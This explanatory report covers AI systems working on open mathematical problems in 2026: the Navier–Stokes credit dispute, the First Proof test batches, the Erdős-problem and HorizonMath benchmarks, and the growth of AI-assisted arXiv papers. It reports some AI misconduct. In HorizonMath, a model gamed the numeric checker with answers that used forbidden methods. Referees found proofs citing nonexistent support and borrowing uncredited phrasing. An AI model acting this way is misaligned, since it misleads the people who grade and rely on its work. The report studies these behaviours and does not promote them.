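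OpenAI therefore solved the official problem, but it did not show that fluids can blow up without an external force. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned the force and named the statements it had proved. But in the opening paragraph it said only that the equations "can develop a singularity in finite time", and many readers probably took this as the answer to the question specialists care about most. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute was still referring to "claims" about the problem, which was to be expected given its slow procedure.

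### The dispute over credit

Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy of forcing a blow-up before either AI-assisted team took up the problem. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it as repeated correction. The mathematician starts with a smooth flow and the force that drives it, then adds a flow that varies over much shorter distances. Each addition makes the fluid more violent near the chosen time but requires only a tiny change in the force. After infinitely many additions, each finer than the last, the flow blows up. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's own results, the total force was too rough for the Clay problem.

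Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year on this approach with help from AI models. According to Scientific American, progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations and then verified it in Lean. The force in their result was smooth. They published it the day before OpenAI's announcement, and Tao immediately wrote that their method was likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced its proof on a call with reporters. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) contrasted this with the Lean files that Buckmaster and Alpöge had already published. OpenAI then released its own Lean files.

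Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using. He had put drafts from the project into Codex, an OpenAI product, and asked OpenAI whether the new model had been trained on them. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes his account that the company told him the model "did not look up user data" but did not answer his question about training. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

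The two sides also disagreed about how to share the credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to let him and Alpöge publish their Euler result first, or to let him write the paper presenting OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Willison notes that the second offer excluded Alpöge because he works for Anthropic. Buckmaster refused both offers.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour about the two men prompted its effort, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler equations. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication. At first it also said it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports a later, firmer statement from the company that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex over the previous two months had influenced the system, even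 through training.

Those two months include 15 August, so the denial covers the period in which the decisive proof existed, but not the earlier months of the project. Outsiders have to take the denial on trust because only OpenAI can inspect its training records, but nobody has produced evidence against it. The two Euler results also differ. The proof by OpenAI's agents needs no force, which would be strange if they had copied a proof that depends on one.

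A rumour can help even if no text leaks. A team that believes a solution exists will put more effort into finding it, and a team that knows the method can narrow its search. OpenAI says it had agents working on all four of Fefferman's statements, so it didn't need a tip to consider an outside force. The rumour probably had more influence on when the company started than on how it found the proof.

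The credit due to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is less disputed. Quanta Magazine says both teams relied heavily on their work, and Fefferman called them the heroes of the story. OpenAI's reliance on it seems clearer in the choice of a forced blow-up than in the details. Lei and Ren trace the vortex and pulses to OpenAI's manuscript and list a result by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and a colleague among related work. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the Clay rule on sharing the prize and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

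### The proof without a force

On 20 November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This answers the question Silvestre had called the main problem. They and Matei Coiculescu also proved the corresponding result for the Euler equations, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents had.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's results by how well people had digested them. He put the Euler proof first, since its authors had written it for human readers. He put the Navier–Stokes paper second, finding its strategy broadly clear but saying it still needed a proper, professionally written proof.

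The strategy is to compute a flow that very nearly solves the equations and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Similarly, the square of 1.414 is slightly below 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly above it, so an exact square root of 2 must lie between 1.414 and 1.415, even though the computer never finds it. For Navier–Stokes, the approximate solution is a flow that looks the same each time one zooms in by a certain factor. To keep rounding errors from invalidating the proof, the computer uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it.

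*AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the released material. The released paper has 79 pages and the Lean library about 600,000 lines. But the Lean proof assumes that a certain numerical profile exists, and the authors had not released the file that certifies this or the interval-arithmetic check. Instead they published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, but once the authors release the file, anyone can check that it is the one they had in November.

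| Part of the unforced proof | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| If the profile exists, the fluid blows up | Lean proof released |
| The profile exists | Certificate unreleased, with only its hash public |
| Bounds on the rounding errors | Check unreleased |
| Written argument | Released, but unpolished |

The Lean theorem is therefore conditional, unlike the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Checking the rest should be quick once the files are out, because it is a finite calculation that others can repeat. Liu wrote in November that nobody had yet checked the proof independently, and on 27 November Lei and Ren still described it as announced. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), a paper by specialists in the field, notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge describe only part of the proof.

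Buckmaster wrote on Mastodon that after September "we couldn't risk waiting". The credit dispute therefore led directly to another early release, this time by people who had said in September that they disliked publishing before their papers were readable.

### Recombination and new ideas

Finding known ideas in a proof is not enough to show that it lacks a new one, though critics of AI mathematics often say that a model has only recombined known ideas. This was roughly Fournier-Facio's view of the non-sofic group. Human proofs are also full of known ideas. Wiles could prove Fermat's Last Theorem only because Ken Ribet had already shown that it would follow from another conjecture, and nobody thinks less of Wiles for that.

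Several kinds of evidence would tell more:

- **How long the ingredients lay unused.** Both papers behind the non-sofic group had been public since 2019. If many experts knew them and wanted the answer, the combination can't have been obvious. If hardly anyone had read both, the model's advantage may have been wide reading.
- **What happens without the ingredients.** A developer could train a model on text that omits an earlier paper and see whether it still finds the proof. This would be the most direct test, but it is expensive and only a developer can run it.
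- **How much help others need.** Gowers's measure of difficulty applies here. If a weaker model solves the problem as soon as someone hands it the two papers, most of the achievement lay in selecting them.
- **What specialists take from the proof.** Lei and Ren name two ideas of OpenAI's that they use in their own. One confines a change in the vortex to a limited region, and the other gives conditions under which two families of pulses can cancel the unwanted force.

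Authors can also say who had which idea. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, one of the September papers, does this briefly. Its authors used Claude to identify the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduce it, added many ideas of their own when simplifying the argument, and used Claude and Codex to formalise it.

The distinction matters for forecasting. If models succeed only when the necessary ideas are already published, they will solve many neglected problems quickly and then slow down, and they will keep failing at problems that need a new theory. Their success rate on the first group of problems would therefore not predict their success rate on the second. Awan suggests that OpenAI's 10,000 agents may be better understood as a very large research workforce than as a mathematical genius. Liu similarly thinks it debatable where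 clever search ends and genuine intelligence begins.

The distinction matters much less for measuring what a model can do now. Everyone who failed to solve the problem had access to the same literature, and choosing from it is hard because 100,000 papers form about five billion pairs, nearly all of them useless. A scientist who needs an answer will seldom care whether the technique is new or came from a paper that nobody else had thought to use.

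Tao would judge the results by a different standard, because he regards solving a problem as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, he warned that a company could solve Navier–Stokes with enormous computing power, keep the process private and add almost nothing to mathematics, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). The forced proof has done better than that, because Lei and Ren had extracted its main ideas and simplified it within three months. By Tao's standard, a recombination of known ideas that people can learn from is worth more than an original argument they can't follow.

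Forecasters could measure this distinction by asking experts, before a model attempts a set of problems, whether they think the tools needed for each one exist. They could then compare the model's success rates on the two groups. The Navier–Stokes results would belong to the easier group, because Tao had said in advance that the forced blow-up looked feasible, and he described the unforced proof as following one of the expected paths. There was no expected path to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. If that also counts as recombination, then a system that can only recombine known ideas can still prove the Riemann hypothesis.

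## Tests that report every attempt

Experts can predict which problems a model will solve only if the list of problems is fixed before the model starts, and scoring those predictions fairly requires the testers to publish the failures too. Several groups have run such tests. The best system's success rate ranged from under 1% to 90% across the tests, mainly because the problems differed greatly in difficulty.

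### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. The eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, had already proved an answer to each in roughly five pages or less. They had never put these proofs online or presented them in a talk, so a model could not have learned them from its training text. In early February 2026 they posted encrypted answers on a website, invited anyone to try the questions, and said they would release the answers about a week later, on 13 February.

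Most of the questions are lemmas, intermediate steps in the proof of a larger theorem. One concerns a network of n nodes, each assigned a number, and the sum of the squared differences between connected nodes. A group of nodes is ε-light if, whatever the numbers, the connections inside the group contribute at most a fraction ε of this sum. In a network that connects every node to every other, any group of up to εn nodes is ε-light. The question is whether every network has an ε-light group of comparable size, with at least cεn nodes for some fixed c above zero.

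*First Proof* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think mostly struggled when given a single try at many of its questions. The paper does not call the set a benchmark, because ten questions are too few and it has no formal scheme for grading proofs that differ from its own.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and posted its attempts on 14 February. The company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of them, including the one on ε-light groups, had a high chance of being correct. It initially believed its answer to question 2 was also correct, but dropped that claim after the official commentary came out and other mathematicians analysed the attempt. Liu reports that expert review also found about five of OpenAI's answers correct. A majority of assessors accepted six answers from Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its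 Gemini model.

OpenAI's corrected tally therefore agreed with the experts' verdict, but it is less clear how much of the work the model did. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to know what AI systems can solve without expert help. They asked participants to share complete transcripts but did not enforce any rules. OpenAI described its supervision as limited, but its staff had suggested that the model retry promising strategies and had asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented on them. For some questions they also picked the best of several attempts, so people did some of the checking.

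The model was also still in training. It solved questions 9 and 10 before the others, so the five answers came from several versions of it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge how much of such work was done by humans and how much by AI. OpenAI conceded that its process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

### The second batch

To settle such questions, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every test in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) themselves. Other mathematicians contributed ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, each contributor also described what was new about the proof and how hard the problem had been.

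The organisers accepted only systems that use publicly available models. They ran four on their own cloud machines between 28 May and 1 June 2026, gave each 24 hours and allowed no further interaction. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that organise calls to existing models, from three academic teams: one at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one at UCLA and one at Princeton.

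Thirty referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three referees read each proof, which passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A referee could count an error as minor only if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing answer. How long a problem had taken people was a poor predictor of how the systems would do on it. Larry Guth had solved his geometry problem in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it, but no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation had taken a group of specialists four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees.

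Systems tended to do best when the literature contained something similar. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, on and off, proving how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. He contributed a variant of that problem, which he thought a good graduate student with access to his paper could solve fairly quickly. Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof into the new setting. Several solutions borrowed his phrasing and labels without citing the paper, which the organisers would have flagged as plagiarism in a human submission.

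ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, did best, but sources differ on its score. The developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reports six correct solutions, while a later press release by the organisers implies seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven". ProofCouncil produced nothing on one problem because OpenAI's servers repeatedly timed out. Its developers exclude that problem from their analysis, which changes the score from six out of ten to six out of nine. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the system's mathematics, but a user who needed that proof would not have had one.

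Mohammed Abouzaid told an audience that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The referees said the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. In some proofs, the systems attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain it.

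### The third batch

The organisers tested five systems in October 2026 on problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October, and its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each system used.

| System | Underlying models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and four others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
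| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more than in June, although the problems were new and the proofs could be longer. MerLean solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so a harness does not always help.

The costs differed even more than the scores. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, or about $5 per correct proof, compared with roughly $23 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, so each of its two additional solutions cost more than $900. Humanize spent about $2,000 and solved none of the problems.

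The organisers had also begun to penalise wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), scores ran from −1 to 1, a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and a missing answer scored 0. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, answering raises a system's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Declining those five saved the referees from reading proofs that might well have been wrong, though the result looks poor in the table.

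A test with ten problems can give only a rough score. A system that solves half of such problems in the long run would get at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time.

### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

First Proof's problems all have short proofs that somebody has already found, while an open problem may have no short proof. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia's AI checker narrowed down the answers before people graded them.

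| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers the AI checker considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Answers with no known earlier solution | 4 |

The AI checker was lenient. It passed 137 answers that people then found to be fundamentally flawed, and it rejected 488 answers. Even if every rejected answer was wrong, it passed 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. This share is f in the formula for the probability that an announced solution is correct, so f would be at least 0.22. If Google DeepMind had announced every answer that passed, fewer than a third of the announced answers would have been even technically correct.

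Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Aletheia did not have the definitions on Bloom's site, so it often gave a technical term a different standard meaning, which frequently made the problem trivial. In other cases the site, or Erdős himself, had misstated the question. A Lean proof would not have exposed these mistakes if its formal statement had contained them too.

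For five of the remaining 13 problems, Aletheia found a published solution. For four more it worked out its own argument, and people later found that somebody had solved the problem before. One of these was problem 397, the olympiad question that GPT-5.2 Pro also solved. That leaves four new results:

- **654 and 1040:** Aletheia solved only part of each problem.
- **652:** the solution follows immediately from published theorems.
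- **1051:** the solution is complete, and Feng and colleagues tentatively call the problem "slightly non-trivial".

The team's experts judged that none of the four would make a research paper on its own. Grading them was also partly subjective. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051, and four accepted a step that the model had attributed to "standard comparison theorems", but the fifth thought the step too loose. They never agreed, so the paper contains a proof from another run.

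Later papers count the new results differently. Liu gives four, while Jiang and colleagues give five new solutions and eight from the literature. The figures to use are those in the revised paper of 5 February 2026, which has four new solutions and nine from the literature. Jiang and colleagues probably relied on an earlier version, because the number of new solutions, once nine, kept falling as the team searched the literature, consulted outside experts and heard from readers after publication. For problem 1089, somebody found the answer in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

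Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this is not a success rate. The 13 include nine problems that somebody had already solved, and the 700 include an unknown number of other problems that were solved or wrongly stated. Some of the 488 rejected answers may have been correct, since people did not grade them. The four new results make up 0.6% of Bloom's list, which measures how often one pass through the list produced something new rather than how often Aletheia could solve a correctly stated problem that was still open.

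Feng and colleagues published the failures on the advice of Terence Tao. Their paper separates finding a solution in the literature from producing one, which the October 2025 announcement about ten Erdős problems did not do. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a larger effort, with 3,800 automated attempts on open questions from research papers, and people still have to assess the results.

### Answers that a program can check

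Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A Latin square of order 3 is a 3 × 3 grid in which every row and column contains 1, 2 and 3. Two Latin squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of numbers exactly once. The square with rows 123, 231 and 312 is orthogonal to the one with rows 123, 312 and 231, because the nine positions give nine different pairs.

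For order 10, mathematicians do not know whether three squares can all be orthogonal to one another. There are about 10³⁷ Latin squares of that size, far too many to try, but a program could check three proposed squares in a fraction of a second. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, call this difference the generator–verifier gap. They used it to build HorizonMath, a benchmark of 103 unsolved problems and ten solved ones for calibration. A program checks each answer in one of three ways:

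- If the task is to find an exact formula for a number, it compares the formula's value with a reference value, usually to 20 digits.
- If the task is to beat a published record, it measures the proposed object.
- If the task is to find an object that may not exist, it tests every property the object must have.

For example, one problem gives a complicated integral whose value is about 1.77425 and asks for an exact formula. GPT-5.4 Pro found one:

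**Γ(¼)² / (8√π) + Γ(¾)² / √π**

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems. Seven of these were calibration problems, so it solved 6 of the 103 unsolved ones, or about 6%. GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved three of those six. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models solved none of the unsolved problems. Wang and colleagues don't report costs in dollars, but they report that the best model wrote about 322,000 tokens, or word fragments, per solved problem.

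FrontierMath Open Problems, from the research group Epoch AI, relies on the same gap. It has 50 problems from working mathematicians, each with its own checking program. Wang and colleagues object that Epoch AI keeps these programs private. They also note that some problems have been removed from the set because somebody solved them. Removing them keeps the set unsolved but makes scores from different months hard to compare.

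Neither benchmark can cover most open problems, because solving them requires a general proof. A program could have directly checked the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is a single explicit map, but not the unit-distance disproof, which concerns arbitrarily large sets of points. The Riemann hypothesis would fit only if it were false, since a program could then verify a zero off the critical line.

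### Conjectures that need a formal proof

A tester can include general statements by requiring a proof in Lean. Adamczewski did this in OEIS Open, a set of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A model solves a conjecture by proving either the statement or its negation, so false conjectures can be solved too.

With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30%, GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate Google DeepMind system built on slightly older models, had solved 9% of the same conjectures. Adamczewski then raised the limit to $200 on a random sample of 100, and Claude Fable 5 solved 44%. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

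Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 each on average. If each of its 345 failed attempts used the full $50, the cost including failures was about $127 per solved conjecture.

The conjectures are easier than readers might expect open problems to be. An AI model selected them from a larger collection and was instructed to leave out famous problems. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and 47% concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no references. Many may have remained open only because nobody had spent a few hours on them.

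*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses much harder problems. Bloom went through the 652 Erdős problems still open on his site and picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave the resulting 68 formal conjectures to five models, with one attempt each and a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

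A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Including failed attempts, GPT-6 Astra costs about $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem.

They also disclosed a mistake in their test. The price of GPT-6 Astra was not yet public, so they calculated its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Each attempt therefore had nearly twice the intended budget. After correcting the costs, they removed a third solution, which had cost $405.

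That solution disproves the oldest conjecture in the problem set, which Erdős made in 1931. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. {1, 2, 4, 8} is one such set, and {3, 5, 6, 7} is another with a smaller largest member. Erdős believed that the largest member of such a set of n numbers must be at least c × 2ⁿ, for some fixed c above zero. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such c exists.

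In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five of the 68. It solved one problem in all six attempts, but it proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which concerns the trees that a network with many connections must contain, in only one of three. A benchmark that allows a single attempt will often miss problems that a model solves only some of the time. The further attempts raised the total cost to over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Another 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions.

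Tests that require Lean proofs also have limits. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while formalising it, especially if Mathlib lacks a standard theorem that the argument uses. The problems also have to be stated precisely, using Lean's existing definitions or short additions to them. A model gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians might accept that as a final answer. None of these benchmarks tests the ability to choose a good question, which the mathematician Daniel Litt says is often harder than answering it.

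### How the benchmarks go wrong

A checking program can accept an answer that contributes nothing. If the task is to find an exact formula for an integral, a program that computes the integral numerically to 20 digits will match the reference value. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject answers that rely on forbidden methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved ten problems within the rules and gave 50 other answers that matched numerically but used forbidden methods. Without the language model's check, its score would have been 53% instead of 9%.

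Even a formula obtained honestly can match to many digits and still be wrong. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number to 12 decimal places but isn't one. Wang and colleagues therefore call such formulas strong conjectures until somebody proves them.

Checkers can also reject correct answers. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from FrontierMath Open Problems because the programs that check their solutions would not recognise correct ones reliably enough.

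Other tasks are impossible. In 1782 Leonhard Euler considered whether two Latin squares of order 6 can be orthogonal, and more than a century later Gaston Tarry proved that they can't. Every model would score zero on a benchmark that asked for such a pair. The three squares of order 10 may not exist either. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of its open problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect solver would score 60–90%. A model that scored 30% might have solved between a third and a half of the solvable problems.

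Requiring a formal proof mostly removes this difficulty, because the model can disprove a false conjecture. An exception would be a statement that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove. The main danger is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Adamczewski thinks at least some of the OEIS conjectures probably have this fault, which would tend to make them easier. When he checked Claude Opus 4.8's results with a second tool, he found an unusual defect in the Lean code of five conjectures, and the score fell from 147 to 144.

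*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a shared library of such statements and offers a partial remedy. The library's contributors also formalise easy special cases of open problems. If someone disproves a case that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

Some "open" problems also already have answers. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 12,151 problem records from 62 sources. About half are labeled "open", but Yao and colleagues warn that they copied this label from the source without verifying it. They judged the status of another 46% too uncertain to label.

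When the benchmark team took a closer look at an early version with 90 problems, it changed the status of six, even though the set had been carefully selected. The team reclassified four problems listed as open because they had been solved in 2026. It also removed two supposedly new solutions, one because the answer was already in the literature and the other because it had been refuted.

Their current benchmark has 200 problems, of which 110 were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 of the solved problems and ten that were still open. Without access to the literature, the best agent solved seven of the 40. With live web access, the best solved 27, nearly always after downloading the published solution. No agent solved any of the ten open problems.

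A tester who allowed web access and counted only accepted Lean proofs might therefore report 68% when the agents' own mathematics accounts for much less. Blocking web access only partly solves this, because the model's training text may contain the answer. According to the solution materials, AI supplied the key mathematics in 55 of the 110 solved problems, so Yao and colleagues also exclude a problem for any model related to one that helped solve it.

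### Measured rates and announced successes

The best scores on problems without a published solution differ enormously.

| Problems | System | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof's third batch | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Sample of OEIS Open | Claude Fable 5 | 44 of 100 | 44% |
| HorizonMath, unsolved problems only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 103 | 6% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | 3% |
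| Erdős problems listed as open in 2025 | Aletheia | 4 of 700 | 0.6% |

The choice of problems affects the success rate more than the choice of model does. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved 70% of First Proof's third batch and 3% of Bloom's selection, so either figure could be an accurate answer to how often AI solves "research problems". Aletheia has the lowest rate in the table even though many problems on its list were easier than Bloom's 68, probably because it ran about nine months earlier and had only one pass.

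OpenAI's October 2026 release can be compared with these tests because the company said how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of its 372 families of results and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions from roughly 4,000 problems, or 6%, in a release that produced headlines about hundreds of solved problems. The paper adds that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%.

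They estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per published family was nearly eleven times as high, between about $1,100 and $11,000. The upper end is close to the $10,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom measured on problems they chose for their difficulty.

Measured success rates on hard open problems are low, although announcements give the impression that AI can now solve most of the problems it attempts. Low rates are still compatible with major discoveries. Bloom has criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, but he considers the AI solutions to three famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, "a watershed moment".

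The low scores also come from tight limits. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed one attempt and $300 per problem, while OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes equations and Alpöge guided Claude for months towards the Riemann proof. A benchmark with a fixed budget and no human help cannot predict what such projects will achieve.

The scores become outdated quickly. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models on the OEIS conjectures, solved none of Bloom's 68, and the next model tested solved two. All the scores in the table predate the November 2026 proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. They are best treated as a minimum for what a new model can do on problems of the same kind, and the 90% does not carry over to famous problems or the 3% to routine lemmas.

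## The volume of claims, the capacity to check them and proposed rules

Like companies and test organisers, many mathematicians now make claims about open problems. They work on the problems with publicly available models and post their results on arXiv, the server where mathematicians share papers before publication. In 2026 the number of these papers grew quickly, while the number of people able to check them hardly changed.

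### A census of arXiv papers

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 papers submitted to arXiv's mathematics categories between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to answer a questionnaire about the AI use disclosed in each paper's text. The model had to support each answer with a word-for-word quotation.

Jin and colleagues call AI use substantive if it contributed to the mathematics, for example by constructing a proof, formulating a problem or formalising an argument. Polishing the language, writing code and finding references do not count. The share of papers with substantive use rose tenfold in less than six months.

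| Month (2026) | Papers | Any disclosed AI use | Substantive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 4.75% | 1.39% |
| April | 5,097 | 5.51% | 2.16% |
| May | 5,525 | 7.78% | 3.15% |
| June | 6,106 | 9.34% | 4.14% |
| July | 6,464 | 14.87% | 7.27% |
| 1–20 August | 4,487 | 24.14% | 14.09% |

Authors who hide their use of AI don't appear in these figures, so the true shares are probably higher. The shares may have grown because mathematicians used AI more, became more willing to admit it, or both. Over the whole period, substantive use was about 12% in combinatorics but only 2% in numerical analysis.

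The 1,712 papers with substantive use contained 717 records of named open problems, where a record is one problem in one paper. The model labelled 510 of these (71%) as fully resolved, with 329 proved and 181 disproved. It labelled another 93 as partly resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear.

The 510 are claims, not confirmed solutions, as Jin and colleagues themselves warn. The model took each label from the paper's own description and did not check any mathematics, so it would label a conjecture resolved even if the announced proof was wrong or had already been published. The 71% is not a success rate either, because people who try a problem and fail seldom write a paper about it.

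The census lists the 50 oldest problems with a resolved label, and some were not open in 2026. Trygve Nagell proved the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem in 1948, and Alexander Grothendieck proved another listed result, a vanishing theorem, in the 1950s. The new papers probably formalised the known proofs. Borsuk's problem, from 1933, is listed as disproved, but Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai found a counterexample in 1993. The sum-product conjecture appears twice because two papers claimed to disprove it. The oldest problems are the most likely to have earlier solutions, so such mistakes may be rarer among the other 460 records.

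Many of the problems are also recent. Jin and colleagues dated only 329 of the 717, and 36 of those were first posed in 2026. Their pipeline also needs checking. They report that the average paper has 1.93 pages and about 105,800 characters, which would mean more than 50,000 characters per page. More than ten volunteers are still comparing a sample of the model's answers with the papers.

### The Erdős problems wiki

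Terence Tao started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems. It separates claims that the census combines. AI solutions with no known earlier proof are listed apart from those where someone later found one, and there are separate categories for literature searches, formalisations and joint work with people.

A census based on authors' descriptions could label problem 397, the old olympiad question, as resolved, just like a problem that really was open. Wiki editors can recategorize a problem when somebody finds an earlier paper, so the wiki's count of new solutions can fall, as Google DeepMind's count did in its study of 700 Erdős problems.

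The wiki can therefore show which kinds of contribution AI has made to one well-known list of problems but, like the census, it can't show how often AI succeeds. A simple count also gives an easy problem as much weight as the unit distance conjecture. Fourteen of the 50 oldest problems in the census are related to Erdős, so readers could use the wiki to check part of the census.

### Referees and journals

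Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, reports that mathematics papers on arXiv rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, a 56% increase. Some of the increase may be seasonal. Craven, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, argues that journals cannot absorb 50% more submissions, and he thinks January 2027 could bring more than twice as many as January 2026. He estimates that he could now produce two papers a day on minor questions in his field and still read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle.

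A shortage of referees lengthens delays even if referees work as fast as before. Suppose journals can review 4,000 papers a month and receive 6,000. The backlog grows by 2,000 papers a month and reaches 24,000 after a year. A paper submitted at that point waits six months before anyone starts to read it.

The extra authors will not necessarily become referees. Craven expects editors to avoid asking people who mass-produce AI papers to referee, because the editors won't regard them as experts. Recognized experts would then receive even more requests. Mathematicians have usually refereed other people's papers because they need others to referee theirs, and this exchange stops working when a model writes papers but doesn't review any.

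AI-written proofs can also take longer to check. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right". He also said that the models don't write in an honest way. First Proof's referees had made a similar complaint.

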